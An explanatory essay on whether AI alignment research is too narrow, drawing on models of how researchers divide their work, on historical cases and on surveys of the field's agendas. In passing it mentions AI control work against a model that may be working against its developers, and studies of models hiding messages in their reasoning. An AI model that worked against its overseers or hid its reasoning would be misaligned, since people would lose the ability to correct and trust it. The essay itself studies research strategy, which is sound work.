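# Independent research institutes and intellectual monoculture in AI alignment

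## What is a monoculture in research, and what could a new institute change?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems, including systems more capable than people, pursue what their developers and users intend. Developers shape a modern AI system's behaviour indirectly, by training a large neural network on text and other data and then rewarding some outputs over others. The finished system can behave well in every test they run and still behave badly in a situation they did not anticipate. Rewarding the right outputs also gets harder once a system produces work that its developers cannot check for themselves.

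Companies, universities, nonprofits and governments all do some alignment research. Frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) have their own alignment teams. Outside these labs, the work is more scattered. The Alignment Project, a fund that Britain's AI Security Institute opened in July 2025, drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Its first 60 grants went to projects in mathematics, economics, cognitive science and other fields. Governments, charities and some of the labs supply the fund's £27 million.

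A research agenda is a line of work with its own central question, methods and assumptions. The most familiar one in alignment is training from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training shifts the model towards the kind they preferred. Interpretability researchers try to work out which computations inside a trained network produce its behaviour. Debate researchers have two models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, hoping that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one. AI control researchers assume that a model may be working against them, and build monitors and access limits meant to prevent severe harm even if it is. Learning theorists look for mathematics that explains what a network learns in training, and when. Other researchers want to design systems that are safe from the start. For example, LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, is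 developing a "Scientist AI" in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

Some people in the field think AI safety research is less varied than it appears. In June 2026 Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the AI Security Institute, and a group of colleagues launched a nonprofit called Resolution, partly because they believe that most safety research at the labs has "collapsed into too few total bets, most of which are purely empirical". They gave no count to support this, and they had an organisation to raise money for. But OpenAI, one of the labs, partly agrees. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that labs are well placed for work that needs frontier models and heavy computing, and that the field also needs "uncorrelated" work by outsiders, which would still matter if today's dominant methods failed to scale.

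Irving's group fears a monoculture, a field in which most people, money or papers depend on a few agendas or on one shared assumption. Their remedy is an independent institute, a research body with its own legal identity, leadership and money, outside the organisations that dominate its field. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence in Cambridge, Massachusetts, is another such institute. The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan founded it with Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety team to do so. Encryption was a cycle of breaking and patching until their colleagues defined security exactly and invented schemes that met the definitions. RESI's founders hope to do the same for AI safety.

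### Three kinds of narrowness

A field can be narrow in its topics, in its assumptions, or in who employs and pays its researchers. A field that is narrow in one of these ways is broad in another more often than one might expect.

A great many laboratories study human genes, but they mostly study the same ones. Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, found that the 16% of genes already in the literature by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature of 2015. The US National Institutes of Health has grant categories for exploratory and innovative research, but the work they funded was similarly concentrated, with 5% of genes accounting for half the publications. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, a later study, found that large-scale experiments often flag little-studied genes, but researchers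 drop them when they write up summaries of the results.

Farming, where the word monoculture comes from, best illustrates how research can seem diverse while resting on narrow assumptions. In 1970 American farmers grew maize from many different inbred lines, so the crop looked diverse by that measure. But most of the seed carried the same cytoplasm (the part of the cell outside the nucleus, which a plant inherits from its mother), because that type made plants without fertile pollen and so saved seed companies labour. The plant pathologist Art Hooker saw the danger that spring. In a passage reprinted in AgWeb's *When the Corn Died*, he wrote that the hybrids varied genetically but the crop's cytoplasm was "essentially uniform". A new strain of fungus attacked exactly that cytoplasm. *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* reports that more than 85% of the hybrids carried it, and that the country lost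 15% of its crop, worth $1 billion at the time.

According to *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024), the epidemic lasted a single year. Seed companies were able to abandon the vulnerable cytoplasm quickly because seed without it still existed. A shared weakness does far less damage when somebody has kept an alternative usable. In research, alternatives do not stay usable automatically, since an approach that nobody has worked on for twenty years has no trained people, software or students.

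Alignment research may also have shared assumptions that would undermine many projects at once if they proved wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan, which covers a broad range of topics, including better human oversight with help from AI, robust training, monitoring, access control and interpretability. Much of the plan rests on a stated assumption that developers will go on building frontier AI within the current paradigm, which means scaling up computation and data and using them for learning and search. Shah, Irpan and colleagues defend this assumption at length, citing the paradigm's record and the lack of a mature rival. They expect their plan to fail fairly gracefully if progress merely stalls, because the dangers would stall too. But they accept that many of their plans "will no longer be appropriate"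 if a new paradigm takes over.

Another shared assumption concerns the number of AI systems. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) say that most alignment research is about how to make one superintelligent system's goals compatible with ours, and leaves aside what happens when there are many systems. They cite well-known papers but give no count, so "most" is their judgement.

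People inside a field find this sort of narrowness hard to see. In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) borrow the phrase "illusion of exploratory breadth" from the researchers Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett. It describes scientists who believe they are searching the whole range of possible answers while they converge on the part their tools can handle. Messeri and Crockett were writing about scientists' use of AI, but the phrase also fits the maize breeders. They also distinguish a monoculture of knowing, where everyone does science in the same way, from a monoculture of knowers, where the people doing it have the same standpoint. The second kind is a reason to consider who founds an institute as well as what it studies. Cryptographers and machine learning engineers, for example, may each question things the other group takes for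 granted.

A field can also be narrow in its employers and funders. Resolution is broad in topic by design, but for now it has only one funder. Its founders plan a portfolio of theoretical and empirical bets, from debate to game theory, and intend to give research directors substantial freedom over direction and hiring in their own areas. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* names that philanthropic organisation as Resolution's "sole funder to start", with $108 million as a base and $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* calls the grant its largest ever for AI safety. If Coefficient Giving changed its mind, every bet in the portfolio could be affected at once, though relying on one funder does not make the research any less varied today.

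### Counting agendas

A plain count of agendas misleads when one of them is much bigger than the rest. A better measure is the effective number of agendas. Take each agenda's share of the field, square it, add up the squares, and divide one by the total:

$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

One way to measure a field's variety is to square each agenda's share of the researchers, add the squares, and divide 1 by the sum. Suppose four agendas have 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent of the researchers. The sum is 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52, and 1/0.52 is about 1.9, so the field has about as much variety as one with two equal agendas. If each of the four had 25 per cent, the sum would be 0.25 and the result would be 4, the actual number of agendas. The sum of squares is also the chance that two researchers picked independently at random work on the same agenda. Ecologists use the formula for species,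 and economists use it for firms in a market.

Its weakness is that somebody has to decide where one agenda stops and the next begins. Here are the same 100 researchers, doing the same work, under four ways of drawing the lines:

| Division of the field | Sum of squared shares | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 70, 10, 10, 10 | 0.52 | 1.9 |
| 70, 30 (the three small agendas merged) | 0.58 | 1.7 |
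| 35, 35, 10, 10, 10 (the large one split in two) | 0.275 | 3.6 |
| Ten agendas of 10 (the large one split in seven) | 0.10 | 10 |

A critic who wants alignment to look narrow can count interpretability as one agenda, while a defender can split it into half a dozen, and neither would be lying. An effective number of agendas therefore means little without the list of categories used to calculate it, and comparisons over time are reliable only if those categories stay the same.

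The field's outer boundary is also unclear. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) identifies three things researchers mean by alignment: that a system reliably does the task its users set, that it does not create or worsen harmful social trends, and that it does not pursue goals of its own that could end in a takeover. Someone who counts all three will find a wider field than someone who counts only the last. The three can also conflict. Reducing a model's factual errors makes it more reliable, but a researcher who fears takeover may object that it also makes a possibly misaligned system more competent.

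The formula can also be applied to funders or assumptions. Resolution has several agendas, but its effective number of funders is 1 at the start. Four equal agendas that all depend on the current paradigm have an effective number of 4 by topic but 1 by assumption.

### When agreement is earned

Narrowness in a research field is a fault when it comes from premature convergence, which means settling on an approach before the evidence justifies dropping the alternatives. Chemists are justified in no longer pursuing phlogiston theory, for example, because experiments disproved it.

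The history of peptic ulcer research includes both a premature convergence and a justified one. Doctors had two explanations for ulcers, too much stomach acid or a bacterial infection. In Singer and Garzino Demo's condensed account, early studies seemed to favour acid, an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria, and research on infection nearly stopped. A few people continued it, and in 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published the evidence that eventually persuaded the field. Medicine then converged on infection as the main cause, this time with good reason, because a doctor who doubted the theory could give a patient antibiotics and see whether the ulcer came back.

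In that account, misleading early results were enough to cause the first, mistaken convergence, without any influence from jobs or money. In the simulations in *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026), communities whose members strongly preferred theories that looked successful also ended up pursuing only a narrow set of them.

Nuclear reactors are the usual example of convergence that money did cause. Most power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as the coolant. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2020) cites the economist Robin Cowan's argument that early military demand locked the industry into this design, although it suited the armed forces better than it suited civilian power stations. The US Navy paid for light-water reactors for its submarines, which gave the design a lead in experience that its rivals never made up. Nobody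 knows how good the rival designs would have become with the same funding.

Researchers often crowd into a topic partly because it is important and partly for other reasons. In Stoeger and colleagues' data, the most studied genes are more important by rough measures. They are three to five times more likely to be genes that people cannot easily do without, or genes that large genetic surveys have tied to a trait. But they receive, on average, 13 times as much attention as the least studied genes. The two ratios measure different things, so the gap between them does not show how much attention is wasted, but they do suggest that importance explains only some of the crowding.

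Replication helps less than it should in determining which kind of agreement a field has. When laboratories come to use the same assumptions, methods and data, their findings confirm one another more easily, and *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) treats that rise in confirmation as a by-product of lost diversity. Evidence should count most when it comes from people who expected a different answer and used a different method, and a monoculture has few such people.

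### Three tests for an institute

A new institute might supply approaches that others neglect. Three tests can show whether it has succeeded. The first is whether the institute itself pursued such approaches. The second is whether other researchers changed what they work on because of it. The third is whether that change produced better science.

An institute's papers, its staff list and a record of who else worked on the subject when it opened will usually show whether it does its own work. The other two tests are about cause and effect, so they depend on what would have happened if nobody had founded the institute.

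Suppose an institute opens to pursue a neglected agenda, and five years later the rest of the field has doubled its work on that agenda. The papers would look much the same whether the institute had persuaded other researchers, or cheaper computers had made the approach start to work and the founders were among the first to notice.

How much a new institute diversifies the field depends on where its staff come from. In the earlier example of 100 researchers divided 70, 10, 10 and 10, the effective number is 1.9. Adding an institute with ten people on a fifth agenda raises it to 2.3 if all ten are new to the field, and to 2.5 if they come from the dominant agenda. If they are the entire staff of one of the small agendas, it stays at 1.9 because the new agenda replaces an existing one. Resolution's founders acknowledge this risk, writing that experienced researchers are scarce and that they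 may be recruiting the same people as other new organisations.

The results test is also hard to apply because someone else might have made the same discovery later. In that case, the institute's contribution is that the discovery came sooner. In most sciences that has modest value, but Irving and his colleagues think superintelligence could arrive within a few years. If so, a lead of a few years could be most of the discovery's value.

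Researchers can't observe what would have happened without an institute, so they look for comparisons: a similar field that had no such institute, applicants who narrowly missed a grant, or an accident that changed one field but not others. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* mentions one such accident, the early deaths of eminent life scientists. Afterward, their long-time collaborators published less in the field and outsiders published notably more, which suggests that a dominant figure had been keeping others out. These deaths are informative because their timing is more or less arbitrary. An institute's founders, however, choose its subject and the year it opens, and they tend to choose a subject that already looks ready to advance, so a simple before-and-after comparison will usually overstate the institute's effect.

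## Why do fields settle on a few approaches too early?

A field can back the wrong approach even though every researcher reasons well. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) illustrates this with a fable about eighteenth-century chemists choosing between the phlogiston theory and Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry. The evidence favours phlogiston by 51 to 49 until Lavoisier does an experiment that reverses the numbers. If all chemists work on whichever theory has more support, they all work on phlogiston before the experiment and on Lavoisier's theory once the news has spread. No chemist has made a mistake, but somebody directing the whole field would want people on both theories while the evidence was so close.

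A researcher can think one theory is more likely to be true and still have a good reason to work on its rival, because plenty of people are already working on the likelier one. The geologist Alexander du Toit kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have proved that no available force could move the continents. Kitcher leaves open whether du Toit was being reasonable, but thinks geology benefited from his work either way.

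### Ten researchers and two approaches

Kitcher's model starts from a return function, which is the chance that an approach succeeds if *n* people work on it. Suppose ten researchers face two approaches, A and B, with these chances:

$$P_A(n) = 0.6\,(1 - 0.7^n) \qquad P_B(n) = 0.3\,(1 - 0.7^n)$$

The 0.6 and 0.3 are ceilings, however many people join. Each new recruit closes 30 per cent of the remaining distance to the ceiling, so early recruits add much more than late ones. This is one of two curve shapes that Kitcher used. He assumed that the two methods could not both succeed, to keep the algebra short, but here they are independent, so both might. The field succeeds if at least one approach does, so its probability of success is $1 - (1 - P_A)(1 - P_B)$.

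| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance that the field succeeds | Expected credit, each A researcher | Expected credit, each B researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.583 | 0.058 | none there |
| 9 | 1 | 0.614 | 0.064 | 0.090 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.632 | 0.071 | 0.077 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.639 | 0.079 | 0.066 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.637 | 0.088 | 0.057 |

Putting everyone on A is the worst choice in the table, even though A is twice as promising as B. The tenth researcher on A adds less than one percentage point to the field's chance of success, while the same person working alone on B would add almost four.

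Kitcher then asked what researchers would do if they cared only about winning a prize. If an approach succeeds, each person working on it has an equal chance of the credit, so a researcher's expected credit is the approach's chance of success divided by the number of people on it. The last two columns of the table give these figures. With all ten on A, each can expect 0.058, so one person gains by moving to B, where the expected credit is 0.090. A second gains by following, since 0.077 on B is more than 0.064 on A. A third would get 0.066 on B but already has 0.071 on A, so the movement stops with eight on A and two on B. Without any planning, the field's chance of success is within one percentage point of what the best possible division would give. Kitcher concludes that ambition, usually regarded as a distraction from the pursuit of truth, can spread researchers out better than a pure concern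 for truth does.

Michael Strevens applied the same kind of reasoning to the priority rule, under which whoever makes a discovery first gets the credit and someone who was a week from making it gets almost nothing. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), he explains the rule as a device for allocating researchers among programmes in the way that benefits society most. It suits cases in which a second discovery of the same thing adds little. How widely the rule spreads researchers across approaches depends on its details. The table assumes that both groups get full credit if both approaches work. If they instead compete for a single prize, and each group wins half the time when both succeed, nine of the ten researchers work on one approach and one works on the other, and the field's chance of success is 0.614.

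### What keeps researchers from spreading out

In Kitcher's model, researchers know how promising each approach is and how many people are working on it. He defended this as an idealisation, because real scientists have a rough sense that too many people are using some method, and the model replaces that sense with numbers. Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg criticised both his model and Strevens's. In the alternative Weisberg describes in *Division of Cognitive Labor*, each research approach is a point on a landscape, and scientists learn how high the ground is only by going there. Researchers who don't know that B is worth 0.3 have no particular reason to try it.

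They also need time to retrain and a salary while they wait for the prize, and the people who review their grant applications or hire them may prefer the established approach. The table doesn't include these drawbacks. In it, the first person to leave A gains 0.032, so a modest drawback to moving would be enough to keep everybody where they are.

Kitcher himself found another obstacle, which has nothing to do with ignorance or expense. In the table the first person on B is the most productive one. Many kinds of research are the other way round, because a lone researcher has no one to build the tools, check the results or take over half the problem. So Kitcher tried a second curve, in which returns are slow at first, speed up as a group forms, and level off when it reaches some full size *M*:

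$$P(n) = c\,\frac{3n^2 - 2n^3/M}{M^2} \quad \text{for } n < M, \qquad P(n) = c \quad \text{for } n \geq M$$

Here *c* is the ceiling. If *M* is four and the ceilings are still 0.6 and 0.3, one person now gets an approach only 16 per cent of the way to its ceiling, two get it halfway, three get it 84 per cent of the way, and four get it all the way.

With all ten researchers on A, the field has a 0.60 chance of success and each researcher can expect 0.060. Anyone who leaves for B alone can expect 0.047, so nobody leaves, even though A would do just as well with four researchers. If two leave together, however, each can expect 0.075. A third then gains by joining them, and the group settles at seven on A and three on B, which raises the field's chance of success to 0.70.

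Kitcher's remedy was a laboratory head who can move a whole group to another approach at once. He thought "a certain amount of local autocracy" might make a scientific community more flexible. A new institute that hires three or four people for a neglected approach at the same time has the same effect, and it can also pay for their retraining. This is the cause of premature convergence that founding an institute removes most directly. But an institute that hires one person for each of ten neglected approaches may leave all ten with too few people to start working.

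### Two approaches that need the same assumption

So far A and B have been independent. Now suppose that both depend on one assumption, that the assumption has a two-in-three chance of being true, and that neither approach can work if it is false. To make the comparison fair, let each approach on its own look exactly as promising as it did in the table, which means that the ceilings rise to 0.9 and 0.45 in the case where the assumption holds. (The return functions are the original ones, without a critical mass.)

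Putting all ten researchers on A still gives 0.583, but putting seven on A and three on B now gives 0.585, down from 0.639. The best split is eight on A and two on B, which gives 0.589. Splitting the field therefore gains only about half a percentage point, compared with more than five before.

B is useful as insurance only when A fails. With seven researchers on A and three on B, an independent B succeeds where A has failed about nine times in a hundred. If both approaches depend on the assumption, this falls to about three times in a hundred, because A fails mostly when the assumption is false, and then B fails too. Adding more approaches that need the same assumption cannot raise the field's chance of success above 0.667, the chance that the assumption is true.

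An approach that looks worse can be better insurance. Suppose approach C has at most a 0.2 chance of success but does not need the assumption that A and B share. With eight researchers on A and two on C, the field's chance of success is 0.610, higher than under any division between A and B. But researchers who want credit will not choose C. With eight already on A and two on B, the first to join C can expect credit of 0.060, compared with 0.071 for those on A and 0.077 for those on B. Kitcher's scheme rewards success and being in a small group, but gives nothing extra for succeeding when everyone else has failed. Real scientists probably do win more fame for that, which would make C a little more attractive.

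Google DeepMind's safety plan covers many topics but assumes that the current paradigm will continue. To the extent that its parts would fail together if that assumption were wrong, it has the same weakness as A and B. Setting up a separate institute does not by itself remove this cause of narrowness. If the institute puts ten more people on B, a count of agendas will show more variety, but the field will be little better protected against a shared failure. Its founders have to recognise the shared assumption, which is hard for people whose training rests on it, and then deliberately choose an approach like C.

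### Early bad luck

In Kitcher's model, the prospects of each approach are fixed and known to everyone. Kevin Zollman studied how researchers learn these prospects and what happens when they learn from one another. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) begins with four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be better or worse. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on whichever treatment seems better, so the first two stay with the old one and the other two try the new one.

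Suppose that the new treatment really is better, but that each trial of it has a 40 per cent chance of a misleading result that counts slightly against it. The chance that both trials mislead is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If they do, all four researchers hear both results and use Bayes's rule to revise their estimates of the probability that the new treatment is better, which become 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All four estimates are now below one half, so everyone goes back to the old treatment. Work on the old treatment yields no information about the new one, so they never return to the better treatment, even though each of them handled the evidence correctly.

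If the most optimistic researcher had heard only about her own trial, her estimate would have fallen to 0.56 and she would have run another. This led Zollman to ask whether scientists can share too much. He simulated groups of up to about ten researchers in three arrangements. In a ring, each researcher sees the results of two neighbours. A wheel is a ring with one member who sees everyone's results and whose results everyone sees. In a complete network, everyone sees all the results. Over 10,000 runs for each size and arrangement, the ring most often ended with everyone using the better treatment and the complete network least often, but the complete network was by far the fastest. Zollman found the same trade-off between reliability and speed when he went through every possible network of six people. Four of the five most reliable networks had so few links that removing any one link would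 have split the group in two.

Limited communication helps because a run of bad results reaches only some researchers, and others keep trying the new treatment. Stubbornness has the same effect. In a later version of the model, Zollman gave researchers initial opinions too strong for a few bad results to change, and well-connected groups then did very well. But researchers who were both stubborn and poorly connected often failed to agree within 10,000 rounds. So a field benefits from disagreement that lasts long enough for a fair test and then ends. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many other known ways of improving a group's decisions, including noise in the messages between its members, work by keeping more solutions under consideration before the group agrees.

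Zollman's claim that his ranking of the networks held for any setting of the model was too strong. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations with a much wider range of settings. Zollman had given the two options success rates of 0.5 and 0.501, which are extremely hard to tell apart. With ten researchers who each made 1,000 trials a round, raising the better rate to 0.51 cut the ring's advantage over the complete network to less than two percentage points, and the ring had no detectable advantage from 0.525 upwards. The ring also helped larger groups less. With 100 researchers and Zollman's own success rates, the complete network found the better option in 99.12 per cent of runs and the ring in all of them, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the complete network.

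Restricting communication helps only where learning is hard because there are few researchers, small batches of data, and options of nearly equal merit. In most of the range that Rosenstock and colleagues searched, it just slowed everyone down. They also point out that it shows researchers less data when good data is already scarce. They prefer researchers who keep testing an option that looks worse, and agreed standards for how much evidence a field needs before it drops a theory, because both let everyone see all the results. *Value of cognitive diversity in science* (Pöyhönen, 2017) used a landscape model like Weisberg's and likewise found that diversity helps only when problems are difficult enough.

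Alignment research may well fall in the hard corner of the model's settings, since nobody can yet run trials on systems far more capable than people, and a method's results on today's systems may be weak evidence of how it would do on those. But nobody has estimated where alignment or any other real field falls among these settings. Researchers on both sides treat their simulations as showing what could happen.

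An institute could supply the stubbornness. In the example of the four researchers, suppose the most optimistic one has a contract to keep testing the new treatment for another round, although she now puts it at 0.46. She has a 60 per cent chance of a favourable result, which would take her back to 0.56, and she would then continue without the contract. To do this, the institute would need funding that lasts through a run of bad results. It need not keep its results private, and it should be able to stop eventually, because a group that can never change its mind only prolongs the disagreement.

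### The ulcer story again

For years, philosophers' favourite historical example of Zollman's mechanism was a 1954 study that supposedly stopped research on a bacterial cause of ulcers.

In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) examined how much research into bacterial causes existed before the 1954 study. They collected English-language papers on the causes of peptic ulcers from 1943 to 1953 and searched the text of 162 of them. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail. The string "acid" appeared in 145. Their search was limited to one database and one language, so it could have missed bacterial research elsewhere. Still, it is hard to see how the 1954 study could have ended work on a theory that hardly anyone was researching.

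The bacterial theory seems to have declined for several ordinary reasons. Its early supporters blamed the wrong microbes, and other researchers could not replicate their results. Edward Rosenow, the best-known supporter, thought the infection began in places such as the teeth and tonsils and recommended surgery to remove it. Meanwhile, surgeons had learned to treat ulcers by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion. During the Second World War, ulcers became so common among soldiers that many doctors blamed stress. The failed replications resemble the early bad luck in Zollman's example, but doctors also had a treatment that helped patients, which gave them a sensible reason to concentrate on acid whatever the ultimate cause.

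Radomski and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a good replacement for the ulcer example. Fields rarely abandon a better theory altogether, they argue, because scientists often attack doubtful results, and the controversy keeps people working on both sides. Wide communication also exposes a mistake to more critics as well as more followers. Their argument leaves the model without a clear historical case but does not refute it. For someone founding an institute, the ulcer story is now mainly a warning that a successful approach can crowd out others. Researchers neglected infection partly because treating acid was useful work. An approach that improves today's AI systems could have the same effect, even if nobody misreads the evidence.

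### When a leading scientist dies

The models leave out power. In a real field, some people have far more influence than others, and newcomers may hesitate to contradict them. The natural experiment described earlier, the deaths of eminent life scientists, gives the best measurement of this. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) identified 452 leading scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. Half had a long illness and about two-fifths died suddenly.

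For each scientist, the researchers took the papers from the last five years of life that listed the scientist as last author, usually the position of the laboratory head. An algorithm then found other papers on the same subject from their keywords, titles and abstracts, ignoring who had worked with whom or cited whom. Each set of related papers counted as a subfield, with an average of 76 papers at the time of the death. This gave 3,076 subfields that had lost a star. For comparison, the researchers built 31,142 subfields in the same way around similar papers by stars who were still alive, matched on journal, year, number of authors, citations and the scientist's age. Before the deaths, the two groups of subfields grew and shrank together.

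After the scientist's death, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison subfields. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent, and after five years this rise had fully offset the collaborators' decline. Judging by citations, the gain was mostly in good work. Outsiders' papers in the most cited 1 per cent of the literature rose by about 38 per cent, while those in the least cited quarter did not rise.

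The newcomers worked on the subfield's central topics but approached them from outside the subfield. The number of papers that cited no earlier work from the subfield rose by about 14 per cent, while the number that cited some did not increase. This is the closest the evidence comes to showing that neglected approaches entered a field because a barrier was gone. Because the new papers were unusually influential, the finding bears on the report's third test, results, as well as on the field test.

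Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders mostly stayed out of a star scientist's subfield because they did not want to challenge a leading figure on that person's own ground. Direct control of money seems to have mattered less than one would expect, since fewer than 1 per cent of the stars who died were sitting on a panel that reviewed grants for the National Institutes of Health. Some subfields stayed closed after the star's death. Fewer outsiders arrived where the remaining researchers were a close-knit group or shared a narrow set of techniques, and where the star's collaborators could restrict access to grants or journals.

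A separate institute could remove part of this barrier. It can employ people who disagree with the leading figures and promise them that their next job does not depend on those figures' goodwill. But it doesn't control journals, conferences or the opinions of other scientists, and its researchers still have to get past these to be read elsewhere. The study also measured what happens after a leading figure dies, whereas a new institute adds a challenger while the leading figures remain in place. The figures don't show whether science as a whole became more varied, because the newcomers came from other subjects. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying the numbers to fields organised differently from the life sciences, which have thousands of small, nearly independent subfields. A leader's death may change much less in a field such as particle physics, where a few organisations own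 the expensive equipment.

### When a field grows

A field doesn't necessarily become less narrow as it grows, even though more researchers can cover more approaches. Johan Chu and James Evans published evidence of this in 2021 in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*. *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, an essay by an immunologist with more than fifty years in the subject, reports that they analysed 90 million papers from many disciplines and used relative citations to measure how far new papers penetrated their fields. The more intense the research in a field, the less its new papers penetrated, and the harder it became to challenge the established canon.

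The proposed cause is that researchers have too many papers to read. According to the same essay, most disciplines now publish about 16 times as many papers a year as they did fifty years ago. Researchers therefore fall back on the works they already know, and it is hard for a new idea to attract enough readers in one place to be seriously considered. In this account, this happens without researchers protecting their own approaches or misjudging the odds of success.

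This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the deaths. Large fields differ from small ones in other ways, such as age, and a mature field may cite the same classic papers year after year because they are right. Citations also record what people acknowledge, which is only a rough guide to what they work on. But if overload is even part of the explanation, spending more on every kind of research will not widen the range of approaches in a large field, and could narrow it further.

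An independent institute can keep a neglected approach alive by protecting its own researchers from the need to cite the canon and follow it. But it can do little about overload, since its papers add to a literature that is already too large for other researchers to keep up with. Alignment has far fewer researchers than most of the disciplines Chu and Evans studied, which should help, but many alignment researchers publish in the journals and conferences of machine learning, which has one of the largest volumes of papers in science.

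## How narrow is alignment research now?

The most detailed map of the field is *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third in a yearly series. It lists papers and posts that alignment researchers published in the year to 30 November 2025, sorted by research agenda. This edition has about 800 links, compared with about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. Most of the increase since 2024 came from a better search, in which the editors gathered more than 3,000 candidate links, had a language model filter them, and went through the remainder by hand. According to Shallow Review's *Methodology*, the field is growing by around 20 per cent a year, which alone would have turned 300 links into 360.

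They ended up with about 70 agendas, which suggests that alignment researchers work on many different things. Some researchers test whether models can hide messages in their written reasoning. Others study the brain circuits behind human social instincts, or try to derive an AI's values from an idealised version of civic debate.

Most of these agendas are small, however. Leaving aside the lists for individual companies, which overlap with the rest, the review has 772 entries under 74 agendas, and half of the agendas have eight entries or fewer. Debate has six and Bengio's Scientist AI has two. The largest, with 57, is red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model or try to provoke it into behaving badly. The review's broad headings divide the entries like this:

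| Heading | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping and controlling a model's behaviour from outside | 222 | 29% |
| Interpretability | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations (tests of what models can do or tend to do) | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 65 | 8% |
| Several AI systems, or AI within society | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to supervise or align AI | 25 | 3% |
| Systems designed to be safe from the start | 13 | 2% |

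Counting each heading as one agenda gives an effective number of 4.5 agendas, while counting all 74 agendas separately gives 42. Three headings account for 79 per cent of the work, but each agenda accounts for less than 8 per cent.

The review probably misses speculative work, such as half-formed theoretical ideas, more often than practical work, such as benchmarks. Its editors spent only about two hours on each agenda, used public information, and admit that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems".

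The series also can't show whether the field is getting narrower, because its categories changed. In 2024 the main division was between controlling models and understanding them. In 2025 the editors replaced it with one between methods that look inside a model and methods that don't, and they split and merged many agendas. Irving's group say that safety research at the labs "has collapsed" into a few bets, but nobody has kept the categories fixed for long enough to check this.

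### Counting people

The number of papers on a topic is a poor guide to how many people work on it. Only 18 of the review's entries, about 2 per cent, cover iterative alignment, its editors' term for adjusting a model's behaviour through successive rounds of training. But the editors estimate that more than 500 people do this "in some sense", on the teams that most labs have for training a model further before its release.

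A separate count of staff at 68 active organisations known for AI safety found about 620 full-time technical workers in 2025. An earlier version found about 300 for 2022, but it missed some organisations that the newer list includes, so comparing the two totals overstates growth. The newer list on its own shows growth of 21 per cent a year, or 77 per cent over three years, which is close to the Shallow Review's estimate. The true total is surely higher than 620, because the list omits many academics and Chinese groups and counts only 15 people at OpenAI. The list is also quickly going out of date, as AI safety research fellowships expected 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026.

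These staff figures give only a rough idea of variety. The count puts each organisation in a single category, so all 40 people listed for Anthropic are counted as interpretability researchers, and about a third of all staff are in a miscellaneous group. The effective number of agendas is about 5 if that group is treated as one agenda, and nearly 12 if everyone in it works on something different. Counting the 500 people who do iterative alignment as one more agenda lowers these figures to 3.9 and 4.5.

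### What the labs publish

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) is the best survey of the frontier labs alone, though it is now two years old. It covers 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39 per cent were about better ways of using human feedback and 24 per cent were about interpretability. Only two papers were about systems that are safe by design, and one was about model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour. None were about the safety of several interacting systems or about controlling a model that might be working against its developers. The effective number of approaches across the 80 papers is 4.2.

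Labs withhold some kinds of research more than others, so their publications give a skewed picture of their work. Interpretability results are fairly harmless to publish, for example, while a paper on how to defend a model may help people who want to attack it. Delaney and colleagues therefore also considered what each company would gain from each kind of research, through its reputation, compliance with regulation, or a more useful product. Companies have good reason to work on human feedback because it makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to embarrass their makers. Delaney and colleagues expected model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design to progress slowly unless governments, charities or academics paid for them.

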